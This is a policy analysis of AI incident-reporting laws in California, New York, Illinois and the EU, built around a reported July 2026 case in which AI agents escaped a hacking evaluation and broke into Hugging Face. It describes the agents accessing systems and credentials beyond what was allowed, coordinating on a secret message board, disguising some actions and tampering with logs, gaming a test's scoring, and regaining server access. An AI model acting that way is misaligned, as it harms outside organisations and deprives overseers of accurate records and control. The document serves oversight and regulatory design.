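The states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so outsiders will see only summaries. California's first annual summary is due from 1 January 2027, according to the text on the legal research site Counsel Stack. New York's follows in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Until a state publishes its first summary, the public cannot tell whether its law has produced any reports. At a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local (2026).

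The fines are small compared with the developers' revenue. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists maximum fines of $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York. If a regulator has a 5% chance of finding a hidden breach, as in the earlier example, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $50,000. A developer that considered only the fine would hide any incident that cost more than that to report. Confidentiality reduces the cost of reporting, but probably not below $50,000 for an incident that needs a serious legal review.

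Other people may expose an incident first. Members of the public can submit reports in all three states, and Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center offers a confidential portal for this. California also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger, but Gluck found no such protection in New York's law. If these channels raised the chance of exposure to 50%, the expected cost of a $1 million fine would be $500,000.

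Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors. The auditors must check compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, including the developer's procedures for identifying critical safety incidents. The law does not expressly require them to check whether the developer reported each incident.

### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an internal hacking test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53.

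This is clearly right for the first three kinds of critical safety incident, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. Gluck's comparison includes loss of property in the loss-of-control category, which might have covered the break-in, but the enacted law mentions only death and bodily injury there.

The deception category is harder to rule out. SB 53 excludes deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring only when it occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion too broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The evaluation nonprofit METR later reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity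 logs. This looks like deception against monitoring, which the test was not designed to elicit.

Even then, the incident would count only if it demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Models able to break into another company unaided arguably show that. But these models were trying to find the answers to a test, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from attacking computers. The state's conclusion is defensible, but Snow gave it on 10 August and METR's findings appeared in late August, so the state may have applied the threshold before it knew about the faked logs.

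New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their 72-hour deadlines would have made no difference even if they had been in force. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that an earlier bill of his, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident.

OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, though lawyers disagree on whether it had to. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in that the victim detects and stops does not clearly fit any of these categories. A large theft of personal data might breach fundamental-rights law, but when OpenAI disclosed the incident, it was unclear whether the models had taken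 any customer data.

The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes, however, that OpenAI has signed the code of practice, which allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Hugging Face break-in fits that description well. The legal question is whether the code can extend the Act's list of harms or only sets deadlines for incidents already on it. Article 55, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires reports only of "serious incidents" and lets developers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance. A signatory that ignored the five-day rule might not be breaking the Act, but would find it harder to show compliance.

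One of the models was unreleased, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. This exclusion would not remove the whole incident from the Act if any of the other models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, was already released.

OpenAI faced little risk of a fine in July. The reporting duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. OpenAI may therefore have reported out of caution, as many companies did in early Item 1.05 filings.

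### Harm thresholds and materiality

The states' harm-based thresholds require less guesswork than a materiality test, because a death or an injury is usually easier to establish than a future loss. But unlike companies that report crashes to NHTSA, AI developers must also decide whether a loss of control caused the harm, which can take far longer than confirming that the harm occurred.

State laws also leave out most of the risk that materiality captures. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control for a day and does no damage, but had a 1% chance of causing $5 billion in damage. Under the Basic test, the expected damage of $50 million might well be material to a listed company. Under SB 53, the developer would have to report the escape only if the model also deceived it in the required way. Otherwise, regulators would learn nothing from the 99 in 100 such escapes that cause no damage.

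The deception category does depend on risk, so it again requires judgement, and a harder judgement than materiality does. Lawyers can interpret materiality using half a century of case law, and can often put a rough price on an incident. They have no comparable guide to a "materially increased" chance of catastrophe. A developer would have to estimate, possibly within 72 hours, how much one episode changed the odds of an event that has never happened.

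Incentives also differ, because companies overused Item 1.05 for fear that the SEC would later say they had disclosed too slowly. An AI developer has less reason to err towards reporting when the category is vague, the fine is small and there are no public filings to compare itself with. In 2026, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which their agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover those cases either.

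### OpenAI's voluntary framework

Some incidents fall outside every rule in the table. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that, in early September, OpenAI admitted it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. The agents had filled a dormant German wiki with thousands of posts. The Next Web found that the episode fitted neither the code's category for security breaches nor its categories for serious harm. OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing such behaviour and published one later that month.

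The framework has three tracks. OpenAI allows itself six business days to disclose a case that is ready for disclosure and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation. It sets no fixed deadline for a case that needs a major investigation. If there are no public holidays, the first two deadlines are eight to ten and 16 to 18 calendar days. OpenAI also decides which incidents qualify.

This fills a gap, because OpenAI can use the framework for strange behaviour that has harmed nobody, and the states would keep any reports confidential. But the incidents that readers most need to hear about are likely to require major investigations, which have no deadline. The EU instead sets its shortest deadline for disruption of critical infrastructure. In the loss model described earlier, a long wait was justified for determining the root cause, but not for reporting whether harm was continuing. OpenAI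 puts each incident on a single track, so a root cause that is hard to find can delay the reporting of everything else.

A company can also gain time by reclassifying a minor investigation as a major one. If it misses the 12-day deadline, it can decide that the case was more serious than it first thought, which may be true. Outsiders could check this only if OpenAI published the date it learned of each incident and any reclassification.

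A voluntary promise may still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for deceptive practices, including misleading claims about safety, so it might bring a case against a company that publicly commits to a disclosure schedule and then ignores it.

### Federal demands and guidance

No federal law generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour when they discover it. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that existing duties apply only when an incident also has another consequence, such as a data breach or a material effect on a listed company. A developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may therefore have no clear duty to disclose it. One bill in Congress would require reports of attempts to evade human oversight, even if no harm had occurred.

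In October 2026, a White House task force demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately. Such a demand does not create a statutory duty, and the speed of disclosure still depends on how quickly a company decides that it has an incident. Immediate disclosure also leaves no time to check the facts. That is reasonable for a warning that a model is still attacking other computers, but a same-day explanation of why the model attacked them would be little more than a guess.

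The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA issued guidance the same month. Such guidance does not normally bind private companies, but California and New York can designate a federal guidance document as a substitute for their own reporting rules. The document's reporting standards must be at least equivalent to the state's, and it must be meant to address catastrophic risk. A developer that chose to follow the designated document would break state law by failing to meet it. Illinois has a similar arrangement but also requires the federal standard to include independent audits.

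Under such an arrangement, New York would still receive a copy of every report a developer sent to federal authorities. California's law doesn't require copies, so its emergency office could go uninformed of incidents that developers would otherwise have reported to it directly.

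## How accounts of the 2026 AI incidents changed

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is unusually well documented. Hugging Face and the developer, OpenAI, both described it on dated web pages within days and revised their accounts as they learned more. In August, outside researchers published an assessment that drew on OpenAI's records. Readers can therefore compare the first account with the later ones claim by claim, which they cannot do with confidential reports to regulators.

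### The first five days

Hugging Face cut off the intruder on Monday 13 July and published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that Thursday. The company reported that a system of autonomous AI agents had entered part of its production infrastructure and accessed "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. It was still assessing whether the agents had reached customers' data, and it did not know which AI model they ran on. It advised users to replace their access tokens.

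Hugging Face's first report was good because it told readers which questions were open, so they knew what to look for in later updates. UnitedHealth's first filing did not mention patient data at all. Hugging Face guessed poorly only about the model. The company wrote that it did not know whether the attacker had used "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one", meaning a commercial model whose safeguards had been bypassed or a freely downloadable model without any. Both possibilities were wrong, because the agents belonged to a developer that was testing its own models.

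On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the break-in to "a combination of OpenAI models" that it had been testing for hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. It named GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month, and mentioned "an even more capable pre-release model". OpenAI had made the connection only a day earlier and called its findings preliminary. The same day, Axios referred to only one model in its headline, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

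### Updates and corrections, 27 to 30 July

Hugging Face answered its own question about customers' data on 27 July, in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post that traces the later edits, the company had found that the agents accessed five customer datasets. This number covers only customers' content and understates the breach, because the agents also reached an internal database and some source-code repositories.

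The company also reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July, according to an extract in skybrian-links.exe.xyz's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. It had reported "more than 17,000" in its first notice, which was still correct.

OpenAI added a list of updates to its page on 28 July. According to the updates, the "pre-release model" was an internal research prototype that the company had never intended to release. During the incident, the agents had also used four accounts on four other online services, and OpenAI had found a few more such accounts in other tests. It did not name the services but said it would notify their owners.

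Hugging Face had written that the agents launched their attack from a code-testing sandbox on another provider's infrastructure, according to Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* (2026). On 28 July, Reuters identified the provider as the cloud company Modal Labs. Hugging Face edited its post the next day to clarify that nobody had compromised Modal's infrastructure. A Modal customer had left an application open to anyone on the internet. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) writes that the agent accessed Modal's systems and, two paragraphs later, that Modal was not hacked.

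On 30 July, Hugging Face corrected its account again to make clear that the maintainers of ExploitGym, the hacking test OpenAI was running, had played no part in the incident. An unknown third party had set up the exposed application and labelled it with the name of a related test, CyberGym. In the same edit, Hugging Face stopped describing the five datasets as if they held ExploitGym's answer key and wrote only of an apparent connection to it.

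*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* defends these changes, arguing that a dated correction preserves what an organisation knew at each point and that only a silent change would be a failure. OpenAI came closer to this standard because it dated its updates and left the original text below them, although a reader who skips the updates will still find the words "pre-release model". Hugging Face changed its text in place, and Forlini calls the edit about Modal quiet. The post links to GitHub, which normally keeps earlier versions, but few readers are likely to look there.

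### The August reports

OpenAI first revealed on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, that its agents had coordinated through a secret message board. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI also revealed in the talk how it learned its agents were responsible. It had asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

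Two longer accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises a 37-page technical report. METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research published a 91-page assessment of the agents' behaviour, according to Fortune (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Until then, the usual assumption had been that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

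The outside assessment was only partly independent. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, though METR reports that, apart from marked exceptions, it removed nothing important to the conclusions. The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They also acknowledge that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their editing decisions.

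The table sets the first statement on each point beside the later one.

| Claim | First statement | Later statement | Days between | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model responsible | Hugging Face, 16 July: unknown | OpenAI, 21 July: GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release model" | 5 | Addition |
| Status of the unnamed model | OpenAI, 21 July: "pre-release" | OpenAI, 28 July: internal prototype, never meant for release | 7 | Correction |
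| Number of models | OpenAI, 21 July: a combination "including" two | OpenAI, 26 August: two, mainly the prototype | 36 | Clarification |
| Accounts on other services | OpenAI, 21 July: not mentioned | OpenAI, 28 July: four accounts on four services | 7 | Addition |
| Duration | Hugging Face, 16 July: "over a weekend" | Hugging Face, 27 July, later reworded: 2.5 days inside its systems, 4.5 days in all | 11 | Clarification |
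| Customers' data | Hugging Face, 16 July: still assessing | Hugging Face, 27 July: five customer datasets | 11 | Addition |
| Content of those datasets | Hugging Face, 27 July: described as answer keys | Hugging Face, 30 July: apparent connection to the test | 3 | Correction |
| Modal's role | Hugging Face, 27 July: attack launched from another provider's infrastructure | Hugging Face, 29 July: provider not compromised; a customer's application was open | 2 | Clarification |
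| ExploitGym's role | Hugging Face, 27 July: wording that implicated the test's maintainers | Hugging Face, 30 July: maintainers not involved | 3 | Correction |
| How OpenAI found out | OpenAI, 21 July: its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" | OpenAI's talk, 5 August: it made the link after contacting Hugging Face | 15 | Clarification |
| Number of agents | Hugging Face, 27 July: "an autonomous AI agent" | METR, 26 August: about 700 | 30 | Correction |
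| Purpose of the attack | OpenAI, 21 July: to get the test's solutions | METR, 26 August: mainly to learn how the test was scored | 36 | Correction, which OpenAI accepts only in part |
| Earlier warnings | OpenAI, 21 July: not mentioned | OpenAI, 26 August: internal alert on 27 June | 36 | Addition |

Some of these labels are debatable. The change from "pre-release" to "internal-only" counts as a correction here because "pre-release" implies a coming release, but OpenAI presented the change as a further detail. The phrase "over a weekend" was roughly right for the time the agents spent inside Hugging Face's systems, but not for the whole campaign.

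Statements about other companies changed fastest, within two or three days. The people concerned could read Hugging Face's post and object, and Modal's chief technology officer publicly denied any compromise. Changes that depended on OpenAI's internal records mostly took two to five weeks. OpenAI may have known some of the facts behind these changes well before it published them, since most of them appeared together in the reports of 26 August.

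OpenAI's 28 July update was true but could easily mislead. It said that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved "in exploiting Hugging Face". The August report adds that on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model had regained administrator access to a server inside OpenAI's own network. That model came from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was about to release, although OpenAI had trained the two differently. The July statement covered only the attack on Hugging Face, but a customer waiting for Astra would probably have wanted to know about the server access too.

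### When OpenAI became aware

At the end of July, Forlini listed several open questions, including when OpenAI realised its models were responsible. The August report gives that date, as well as several earlier dates when OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff knew | Days before public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | 56 |
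| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents using a message board during a hacking test | 24 |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal software server | 16 |
| 19 July | A security alert revealed unexpected agent activity inside OpenAI's network | 2 |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face | 1 |

On 27 June, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the discovery on 5 July, OpenAI took the server offline, repaired it and warned the company that makes the software. It resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, two weeks after the June alert.

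For the break-in itself, awareness began on 20 July. The earlier alerts came before the attack, so they cannot have been about it. On 17 July, OpenAI was still contacting Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data. If 20 July is the right date, OpenAI reported very quickly.

But the agents' escape from their test environment was itself an incident, and 27 June is the better date for it. By then, the responders had traced the activity to a specific test and knew that agents were using a shared server to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. This was enough to show that containment had failed, even without a known victim. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A report in June would have been about a near miss, which most of the new AI laws do not cover.

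The date a company becomes aware of an incident also depends on whose knowledge counts. The responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not. Under a rule like HIPAA's, a company discovers a breach when anyone on its staff knows of it. If a rule counted only what senior managers knew, poor internal communication would postpone the deadline, and the company would have little reason to communicate better.

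No outsider has confirmed these dates. METR and Redwood Research had agreed not to examine OpenAI's investigation, and they did not see the technical report before OpenAI published it. To check when awareness began, a regulator would need the original alerts and the responders' messages about them.

### The EU AI Office's questions

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in to the EU AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the AI Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases.

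Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites an October Euronews report that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information after judging the documents they had disclosed insufficient. The request to Anthropic followed a case in which one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

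Her list suggests what the Office found missing, and it fits the gaps in OpenAI's July page. The page described OpenAI's security measures at some length, but it named METR and Redwood Research without including any findings from them. It credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity and did not mention that responders had seen a related problem in June.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the Office's first formal requests to 24 August. If these are the requests that Euronews described, the Office sent them two days before OpenAI published its technical report. The Office's criticism would then apply only to OpenAI's earlier account, which the report replaced with a fuller one.

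Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had sent no formal report about a separate incident known as "RubyGems", though the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Informal contact can warn a regulator just as quickly as a formal report, but a formal report has a date and fixed questions, so the regulator can later compare it with an amendment.

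### Incidents that companies disclosed late

OpenAI was much slower in another case, taking a month to tell Australia that OpenAI agents had accessed a Medicare statistics portal. It later admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings. A month of investigation can make a first report more accurate, but during that time the portal's operators had no warning from OpenAI to check their own records, and organisations often keep detailed logs for only a limited time.

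Publicity may explain some of the difference. Hugging Face had already publicly reported an attack by an unknown AI model, so OpenAI could either explain the attack or be found out. A developer faces no such pressure when the other party has not noticed the incident or has kept quiet about it.

Visitors to the German wiki could see the posts that OpenAI's agents had left there, but could not easily tell which company's agents had written them. OpenAI did not publicly acknowledge the episode until September. The reporting rules did not cover it, so the company largely chose when to disclose it.

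Google took nearly two months to disclose an incident involving its Gemini model. In October, Anthropic published an account of unintended actions by its models, including a case involving visa forms. A company that describes many cases together can include small ones that it would never announce separately. But unless it gives the date it discovered each one, readers may not be able to tell how long each went undisclosed.

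These delays make early and late reporters hard to compare. A company that waits two months can publish one finished account and never amend it. Hugging Face and OpenAI published within days, and their accounts then changed on at least 13 points. Ranking companies by number of corrections would favor the slowest reporters, even though they left readers uninformed for most of that time.

### Why AI failures are slow to describe

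#### Attributing actions to a model

After the break-in, Hugging Face had a detailed record of the agents' actions but did not know whose agents they were. They were OpenAI's, and OpenAI did not know whom they had attacked. The companies made the link on 20 July by comparing evidence. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

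Working out which model had done what took longer. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and on the prototype used the same message board and shared credentials and techniques, so one agent could find a way in and another, running on a different model, could use it later. Reports in the first week therefore could not accurately identify "the model responsible". The phrase was also slightly wrong, because OpenAI attributes the main attack to the prototype and a smaller number of specific actions to GPT-5.6 Sol.

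#### Missing and unreliable records

METR and Redwood Research received more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, some with very long chains of reasoning, but a small part of the relevant activity was missing. The researchers could not read everything themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They still do not know why many of the attacking agents stopped at the same time on 12 July.

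The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In about 7% of the records the researchers evaluated, agents had successfully disguised some of their actions, always on a small scale. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different copies of the records. An investigator who has only one copy cannot tell whether an agent altered it.

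Even complete records can mislead someone new to them. The researchers first thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often in the messages, meant a stage of a large project. On their third visit to OpenAI, in mid-August, they learned it was an agent's name. If they had published after the second visit, they would probably have misdescribed how the agents organised themselves.

Hugging Face's figure of 17,600 actions includes only those the company could recover, so the true total may be higher.

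#### Behaviour that does not repeat

Investigators cannot simply rerun this incident. It arose from hundreds of agents reading and answering one another's messages, and a small change in an early message might have led them to act differently. OpenAI had also rebuilt the affected servers and locked away the prototype, which made the company safer but removed the original conditions.

OpenAI built a new test that measures how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. A developer could therefore truthfully report two very different rates for the same model, and a regulator would learn little from either without a description of the setup.

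#### Unsettled causes

OpenAI's explanation of the agents' purpose changed more slowly than the reported facts of the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that all evidence suggested the models were "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test. By late August it had identified four contributing patterns: cheating to earn a higher score, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents. It still considered searching online for solutions a primary cause.

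METR's researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Many agents could already produce the correct answer but believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI confirms that the agents mistakenly believed this. Its version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

These explanations overlap, and the evidence for one contributing cause is strong. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This supports the view that agents turned to the message board when they were stuck, but it does not show whether they attacked Hugging Face to find answers or to study the scoring.

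The agents' written reasoning can help settle such questions. But *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cautions that an agent's account of itself is a lead for investigators, not proof of a motive. In its July wording, OpenAI claimed more than it could have known after one day. If it had described the search for solutions as its current best explanation, it would have had less to correct.

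### No error rate from a few cases

The table includes only topics on which the account changed, so its five corrections out of 13 changes do not mean that 38% of early statements about AI incidents are wrong. It leaves out statements that held up, such as Hugging Face's finding that nobody had tampered with its public models. It also counts each topic once, whether the original statement was a single word or a whole paragraph.

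The choice of incidents is just as selective. Journalists, two company investigations and an outside assessment examined the Hugging Face break-in, so errors in the first account were much more likely to be found than errors in accounts of minor incidents. The companies also disclosed most of these cases voluntarily. Internal reports on incidents that developers never disclose could be more accurate than these accounts or much less accurate.

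Even if a researcher drew five incidents at random and found that three of the first reports needed a correction, the 95% confidence interval for the true correction rate would run from about 15% to 95%. A useful estimate would require dozens of first reports, including those on dull incidents, and the final accounts to compare them with. Developers now send some of those reports to regulators in California and Brussels, but outside researchers cannot read them.

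## A deadline and amendment structure for AI failures

Nobody yet knows how often early reports of AI failures are wrong, so a regulator choosing a deadline has to rely mainly on the track record of cyber and crash reports. It can also test each possible rule against the Hugging Face break-in, for which most of the dates are public. The main options are one report due quickly, one report due later, several reports at set times, and a brief notice followed by an independent investigation.

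### The case for each design

A single report due within 24 hours gives the earliest warning and leaves managers little time to persuade themselves that nothing reportable has happened. If the form asks only for facts that staff can observe on the first day, the report may have few errors. But it will lack detail, and the developer never has to replace it with a better one.

A single report due after 15 days, the usual deadline in California, lets engineers deal with the incident first and gives the regulator one document to read. In the Hugging Face case, nine of the 13 changes to the public account came within 15 days of the statement they changed, so waiting 15 days to report would have avoided many of them. But other developers whose systems had the same fault would have heard nothing in the meantime.

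Under staged reporting, each fact is due when somebody is likely to know it. In the loss model described earlier, separate deadlines for two facts produced about half the loss of the best single deadline. However, staging creates more paperwork, and about 15% of the incidents notified in DORA's first year had no final report by the cut-off.

Independent investigations depend least on the developer's honesty, which matters when the developer holds the only logs. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief, recommends them for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The Decoder reports that METR has also called for them.

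METR's inquiry at OpenAI shows how much work such investigations take. METR planned two days on site but went back twice, partly because the data it first received was incomplete. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* stresses that such a brief review is not a comprehensive investigation of root causes. A regulator could fully investigate only a few incidents a year.

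### When reports on the break-in would have been due

OpenAI's technical report gives five dates from which a deadline could have run. The table shows when reports would have been due and what OpenAI's staff apparently knew by then. Times are in UTC.

| Start of the deadline | Due after 24 hours | Due after 72 hours | Due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: a team sees agents using a message board and forbidden internet access | 27 May: those observations | 29 May: the same | 10 June: the same |
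| 27 June: responders trace an alert to a hacking test | 28 June: agents are using a server to communicate and reach other parts of the network | 30 June: the same | 12 July: also the server takeover found on 5 July, and the repairs |
| 5 July, 19:50: responders open an incident over the server | 6 July, 19:50: the takeover and first repairs | 8 July, 19:50: also that tests have resumed | 20 July, 19:50: possibly the link to Hugging Face |
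| 19 July, 12:03: a new alert | 20 July, 12:03: a new intrusion inside OpenAI, possibly the link | 22 July, 12:03: the link and the models involved | 3 August, 12:03: also four accounts on other services |
| 20 July: OpenAI makes the link | 21 July: the link and the models involved | 23 July: the same | 4 August: also four accounts on other services |

The trigger matters much more than the length of the deadline. Counting the deadline from 20 July instead of 26 May postpones a 24-hour report by 55 days, while lengthening the deadline from 24 hours to 15 days postpones it by only 14.

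A later report could also have been more misleading. If a 15-day deadline had run from 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July. OpenAI could have described the server takeover, its repairs and its warning to the software's maker, and would probably have considered the problem fixed. But its agents had returned to the internet on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems when the report fell due. If the rule had required only one report, that mistake could have stayed on the record.

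An earlier notice might have helped. A notice due on 28 June would have reached a regulator 13 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, and one due on the evening of 6 July would have arrived just before OpenAI resumed the hacking tests. Either notice might still have changed nothing, because OpenAI's on-call staff had advised that the test could continue, and a regulator reading one page might have agreed. But if the form had required OpenAI to state whether the agents were still running and could reach outside systems, someone there would have had to check.

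According to OpenAI, agents in an unrelated research task used exposed Hugging Face user tokens on 26 May to create a repository, then built a relay to the internet on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has found no connection between this and the July attack. Still, if a report had led staff to check those logs, Hugging Face could have learned that OpenAI's agents were using its customers' credentials more than six weeks before the break-in.

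Hugging Face's own deadlines are simpler to work out. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the agents' last action at 14:14 on 13 July, around the time the security team cut off their access. Counting from then, reports would have been due on 14, 16 and 28 July. Hugging Face published its first notice on 16 July and its detailed timeline on 27 July, close to the schedule that 72-hour and 15-day deadlines would have set. The detailed timeline resolved whether the agents had reached customers' data, which the first notice had left open.

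The dates support staged reporting. It would have required OpenAI to correct its false reassurance of 12 July after discovering the link eight days later, though it would not have prevented the reassurance. Independent investigators might have done more if they had arrived early. METR's team reached OpenAI eight days after the public disclosure, and the same delay after a notice on 28 June would have put them there on 6 July. However, no regulator would have sent a team to investigate an alert that the company considered minor. The best arrangement is probably staged reports for every qualifying incident, with an independent investigation when early reports show that an incident is serious.

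### The parts of a staged rule

A staged rule for AI failures could have eight parts. Some rest on evidence from other reporting systems, others on analogy or judgement.

| Part | Possible rule | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Staff learn that a model got past a control and reached a system it should not have, or receive a credible report that it caused serious harm | Analogy with crash reports |
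| First notice | Due in 24 hours, limited to facts that staff can know or check at once | Analogy with DORA |
| Labels | Every answer marked known, estimated or unknown | Judgement |
| Updates | Day 3 if people may still be in danger, then days 15 and 45 | Evidence for fixed dates; judgement for these particular days |
| Corrections | Due 24 hours after staff learn that an answer is wrong | Judgement, informed by the Cruise case |
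| Incident number | One number for all reports on an incident, with every version kept | Evidence from US health and crash databases |
| Final report | Due on day 90, with causes and any open questions | Analogy with NIS2 and DORA |
| Logs | Preserved from the trigger onwards | Analogy with the EU AI Act |

### A trigger without a finding of cause

A company has to report a crash to NHTSA if its driving system was engaged shortly beforehand, whether or not the system was at fault. A similar trigger for AI would depend on what the model did or what someone says it did, so the developer would not have to decide whether the incident was material or whether its model caused the harm. As under HIPAA, the deadline would start once any employee knew of the incident. In this case, it would have started on 27 June, when the on-call responders discovered it.

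OpenAI is already writing something similar for internal use. Its planned triggers for escalating an incident include trying to get around boundaries, coordinating with other agents without authorisation and bypassing other companies' security. A regulator could adapt such a list.

US federal guidance from October 2026 also defines incidents by the model's behaviour. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The definition excludes cases in which an attacker directed the agent. That exclusion makes sense for statistics but is awkward in a reporting trigger, because the developer may need days to find out whether an attacker was directing the agent. A first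 notice should cover incidents with or without an attacker and leave the classification for later.

A broad trigger could produce too many reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Wei and Heim (2025), counts near misses as incidents, and GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover them. But METR found that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests alone. If each blocked attempt to cheat required a notice, there would be too many to read.

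Developers could instead report blocked attempts as monthly totals and send a separate notice only when a control fails. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent tried to reach the internet through the shared server and failed. That attempt would add one to the total for May. On 26 May, agents succeeded, which would require a notice.

NHTSA's estimates for reading the 9,574 crash reports it expects each year add up to about 6,600 hours, or the work of roughly four full-time analysts. AI incidents may take longer to understand, but a small office could probably handle thousands of reports a year.

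Mandatory notices will still miss incidents that the developer cannot see. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws on reporting systems in other sectors to argue for combining mandatory and voluntary reports. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that a developer may be unable to see incidents once other people run its model on their own computers, and calls for reporting to also cover the businesses that deploy models. A hospital could then report an agent's mistake without first persuading the developer that its model was responsible.

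### What to ask on the first day

The first notice should help other people protect themselves. It should give the time of discovery, the observed behaviour, the model and its tools, the known effects, whether the danger is continuing, and any steps others should take. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that reports also identify the exact model and system version, and the settings investigators need to recreate the run. Most of this is in the developer's records, so staff can copy it without an investigation.

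The first report can leave out the cause. Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template with a field in which reporters should describe observable behaviour and avoid causal explanations. A later field requires them to describe suspected contributing factors, although they can tick "unknown" in the list beside it. A first-day form could make both questions about causes optional, because a required text box encourages reporters to guess.

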